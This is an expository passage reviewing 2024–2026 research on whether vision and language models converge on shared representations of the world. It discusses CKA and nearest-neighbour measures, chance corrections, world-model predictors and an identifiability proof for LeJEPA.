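Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, concluded roughly that agreement between networks shows they have found the world's structure. They compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks represented images more alike than those that did badly. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the pictures.

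"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The title refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. Pictures and text are the shadows in this analogy, and the hypothesis is that large networks increasingly recover the reality that casts them. One argument in the paper is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so networks trained on many tasks have fewer ways to differ.

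They also give a mathematical argument about an idealised world of separate events. Certain learners arrange events by how much more often two of them occur together than chance would produce:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))].

If two events each happen 10 per cent of the time and happen together 5 per cent of the time, they coincide five times as often as they would by chance. This ratio is the same in pictures and in words, so a learner trained on either arrives at the same arrangement. But the argument assumes that every event has exactly one picture and one description, and that neither loses any information. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues call this an important limitation, and note that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

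### Two measures of likeness

Two networks may use different numbers of activations and arrange them differently, so researchers compare how each network relates a set of items to one another. Nearest-neighbour overlap takes the *k* items closest to each item in each network and reports the average share that the two networks have in common. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses all the items at once. It makes a table of the similarities between every pair of items in each network, centres both tables so that their rows and columns average zero, and computes

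CKA = ⟨*K*<sub>*A*</sub>, *K*<sub>*B*</sub>⟩ / (‖*K*<sub>*A*</sub>‖ ‖*K*<sub>*B*</sub>‖),

where the numerator multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds the results. Both measures are 1 for identical arrangements.

In the simplest case, each network places every item at a point on a line, and CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists of positions.

| Network | Cat | Dog | Horse | Car | Van | Bus | Overlap with A, *k* = 1 | CKA with A |
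|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 21 | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 23 | 21 | 0 | 0.97 |
| C | 1 | 0 | −100 | 20 | 21 | 23 | 1 | 0.32 |

Network B keeps animals apart from vehicles, as A does, but gives every item a different nearest neighbour from the one it has in A. Network C gives every item the same nearest neighbour as A but puts the horse far from everything else. The overlap between A and B also depends on *k*. It rises from 0 at *k* = 1 to 1 at *k* = 2, because each item's two nearest neighbours are the rest of its group.

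### Corrections for chance

The CKA between even unrelated networks is above zero, and it rises with the number of activations. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deep networks because they have more pairs of layers to compare. Large networks are usually both wide and deep, so they could seem to converge for these reasons alone.

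Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures. They repeated the comparison many times with shuffled captions, including the search for the best layers, and found the level τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceeded. They then replaced each real score *s* with (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if *s* was below τ.

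Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned pictures. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but found little evidence that they converge on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

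In October, Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that the correction can itself remove the trend. The average CKA after shuffling is √(*d*<sub>*A*</sub>*d*<sub>*B*</sub>)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of items and *d* is roughly the number of dimensions a layer actually uses. With 1,024 items and layers that use 100 and 400 dimensions, this average is about 0.20. The search for the best match among shuffled captions tends to pick the layers where this chance level is highest, and these need not be the layers that matched best with the real captions.

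Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.50 and a τ of 0.20, while a larger one has 0.55 and 0.40. The corrected scores are 0.38 and 0.25, so the larger model looks less aligned after correction. The correction had a similar effect on the LLaMA-1 models, changing the rank correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, although there were only three sizes. For the Pythia models, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best ones, CKA trended in the same direction after correction in all four model families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right.

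Their results also cast doubt on the neighbour trend. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme activations before comparing networks. For the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, the rank correlation between model size and neighbour overlap was 0.84 with clipping and −0.92 without it. Because the trend reverses when the clipping is removed, it is weak evidence that the networks are converging at all.

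### Larger collections of pictures

With only 1,024 pictures, two networks may agree on an item's neighbours because the collection contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours in much larger collections. With ten neighbours, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pictures to 0.008 among 15 million. The lower figure is still far above chance, which would be less than one in a million. But the vision model's closest match for a photograph of a car might show another car in the same pose, while the language model's closest caption might describe the same make of car in any pose.

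Overlap stayed steady when Koepke and colleagues increased *k* in proportion to the collection. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute at least part of the fall to the comparison becoming finer, as it does in the table when *k* drops from 2 to 1. This explanation is consistent with Koepke's conclusion that vision and language models share broad categories but not fine detail. The lack of fine agreement doesn't show that either model is wrong, since pose and make are both real features of cars.

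In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues argue that some global structure does converge. They connected all the items in each network by the shortest possible set of links and found that more capable models shared more links, although the exact distances matched much less closely. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little to neighbour overlap.

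### Networks that predict the results of actions

Learning to predict what actions do might push networks towards a common structure more strongly than learning to recognise pictures. In August 2026, Li, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* using DINO-WM, the planning system that uses an encoder trained in advance. They built versions with seven different encoders, trained a predictor for each in five simulated environments, and compared the predictors' activations with those of the predictor in the version that planned best overall.

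In most environments, the predictors for two encoders trained quite differently from the reference encoder became more like the reference predictor during training. The encoders were already somewhat alike, but this does not fully explain the result, because neighbour overlap was usually lower in the predictors after one pass through the data than in the encoders, and then often rose again by the tenth pass. The researchers also inserted layers from one predictor into another, with a small trained adapter between them, and several of the combined systems still planned well.

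The exception was ResNet, the only encoder that was not a transformer. Its predictor stayed unlike the reference in all five environments. Poor planning does not seem to fully explain this, because in one maze the ResNet version reached the goal 76 per cent of the time, slightly more often than three versions whose predictors closely resembled the reference. All the predictors had the same design and objective, and all the encoders whose predictors converged were transformers. The agreement may therefore come as much from shared architecture as from the environments.

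### Agreement and independence

As with the detectors that contradicted Weber, agreement between networks is good evidence only if they could have gone wrong separately. Networks trained on the same clinics' photographs, for example, would probably make the same mistake about rulers. Suppose ten networks each have a 20 per cent chance of misrepresenting some fact. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that their shared training data misleads all of them, that chance rises to at least 5 per cent, and adding a thousand more networks would not bring it below that.

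Vision and language models are less independent than they seem. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, and they write captions to fit the pictures. Most towns have more drains than wedding cakes, but wedding cakes appear far more often in both photographs and stories.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found direct evidence that training data affect agreement, since language models and text-embedding models agree more about common English words than about rare ones. They suggest that every network records roughly the same attributes for each object, plus its own errors, which shrink in proportion to the square root of the word's frequency. A word four times as common would then have half the error. This would explain why networks with more data agree more, but it doesn't show whether they are converging on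 facts about cats or about how people write about cats.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, think that human experience explains the agreement. People encounter mountains and trails together, so the two also appear together in their texts and pictures. The word "dragon" has nearly the same neighbours in English as in Portuguese, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents, even though dragons do not exist. Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks share a structure but argue that this does not show the structure is accurate. They also reject the further claim that it reveals reality at its most fundamental.

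Their objection to the last claim is convincing, but Huh and colleagues define their target more modestly, as the probabilities of the events that produce the data. The dragon example still matters for this definition because it shows that networks can agree about something that exists only in human descriptions. Networks could also agree about horses because of human descriptions, although what they agree on could still be accurate.

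Landau and Keren point out that agreement does not solve Fodor's disjunction problem, because two networks that made the same mistakes would match perfectly. They recommend studying what the rest of a network does with a state, which comparisons of neighbours and similarities leave out.

### When a network must recover the true variables

Another approach is to prove that a certain kind of training must recover the variables behind the data. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) does this for LeJEPA, a method that trains an encoder to give similar codes to related observations, such as successive frames of a video. To stop the encoder from giving every observation the same code, LeJEPA also pushes the codes towards a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with the same width in every direction.

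Suppose the images show a lamp whose position and brightness vary. The encoder receives only the images. The proof guarantees that it recovers both variables if the world meets four conditions:

- The variables are independent of one another, and so are their changes.
- Their overall distribution stays the same from one observation to the next.
- Each variable's next value depends on its current value plus independent noise.
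- The variables have a Gaussian distribution, and each changes according to *z*′ = ρ*z* + √(1 − ρ²)η, where η is Gaussian noise and ρ is a number between 0 and 1.

The code must also contain as many numbers as there are variables, and training must reach the best possible result. The code is then *Qz*, where *z* lists the true variables and *Q* is a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

The proof splits any code into parts that are linear, quadratic, cubic and so on in the variables. Between one observation and the next, the linear part has a correlation of ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, a purely linear code has a correlation of 0.9, while a code whose variance is four-fifths linear and one-fifth quadratic has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81, or 0.882. Training the codes of successive observations to be similar therefore favours the linear code. Klindt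 and colleagues also prove that among worlds that meet the first three conditions, only Gaussian ones guarantee linear recovery.

Because of the rotation, one number in the code might be the sum of the lamp's position and brightness and the other their difference, each divided by √2. The rotation doesn't change the distances between states, so it doesn't affect a planner that only needs to get close to a goal. But someone who wanted to change the brightness alone would first have to work out the rotation. *DSReg* (2026) argues that no training criterion based only on the distribution of the codes can remove this ambiguity.

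The theorem's conditions are hard to meet even for a simple robot. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. A linear function of the true joint angles explained up to 95 per cent of the variation in the codes when they drew the angles from a Gaussian distribution, but at most 50 per cent when the images came from the movements of an arm trained to reach targets. Those movements violated several conditions at once, so the experiment does not show which violation mattered most. The theorem also does not cover the effects of actions, which must be learned separately.

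The theory suggests how networks could agree and all be wrong. If a variable is not Gaussian, the best code may keep its values in order but stretch some parts of the range and squeeze others. Two networks trained separately in the same world could then learn the same distortion. Their neighbour overlap and CKA would both be close to 1, even though neither had recovered the variable's true scale.
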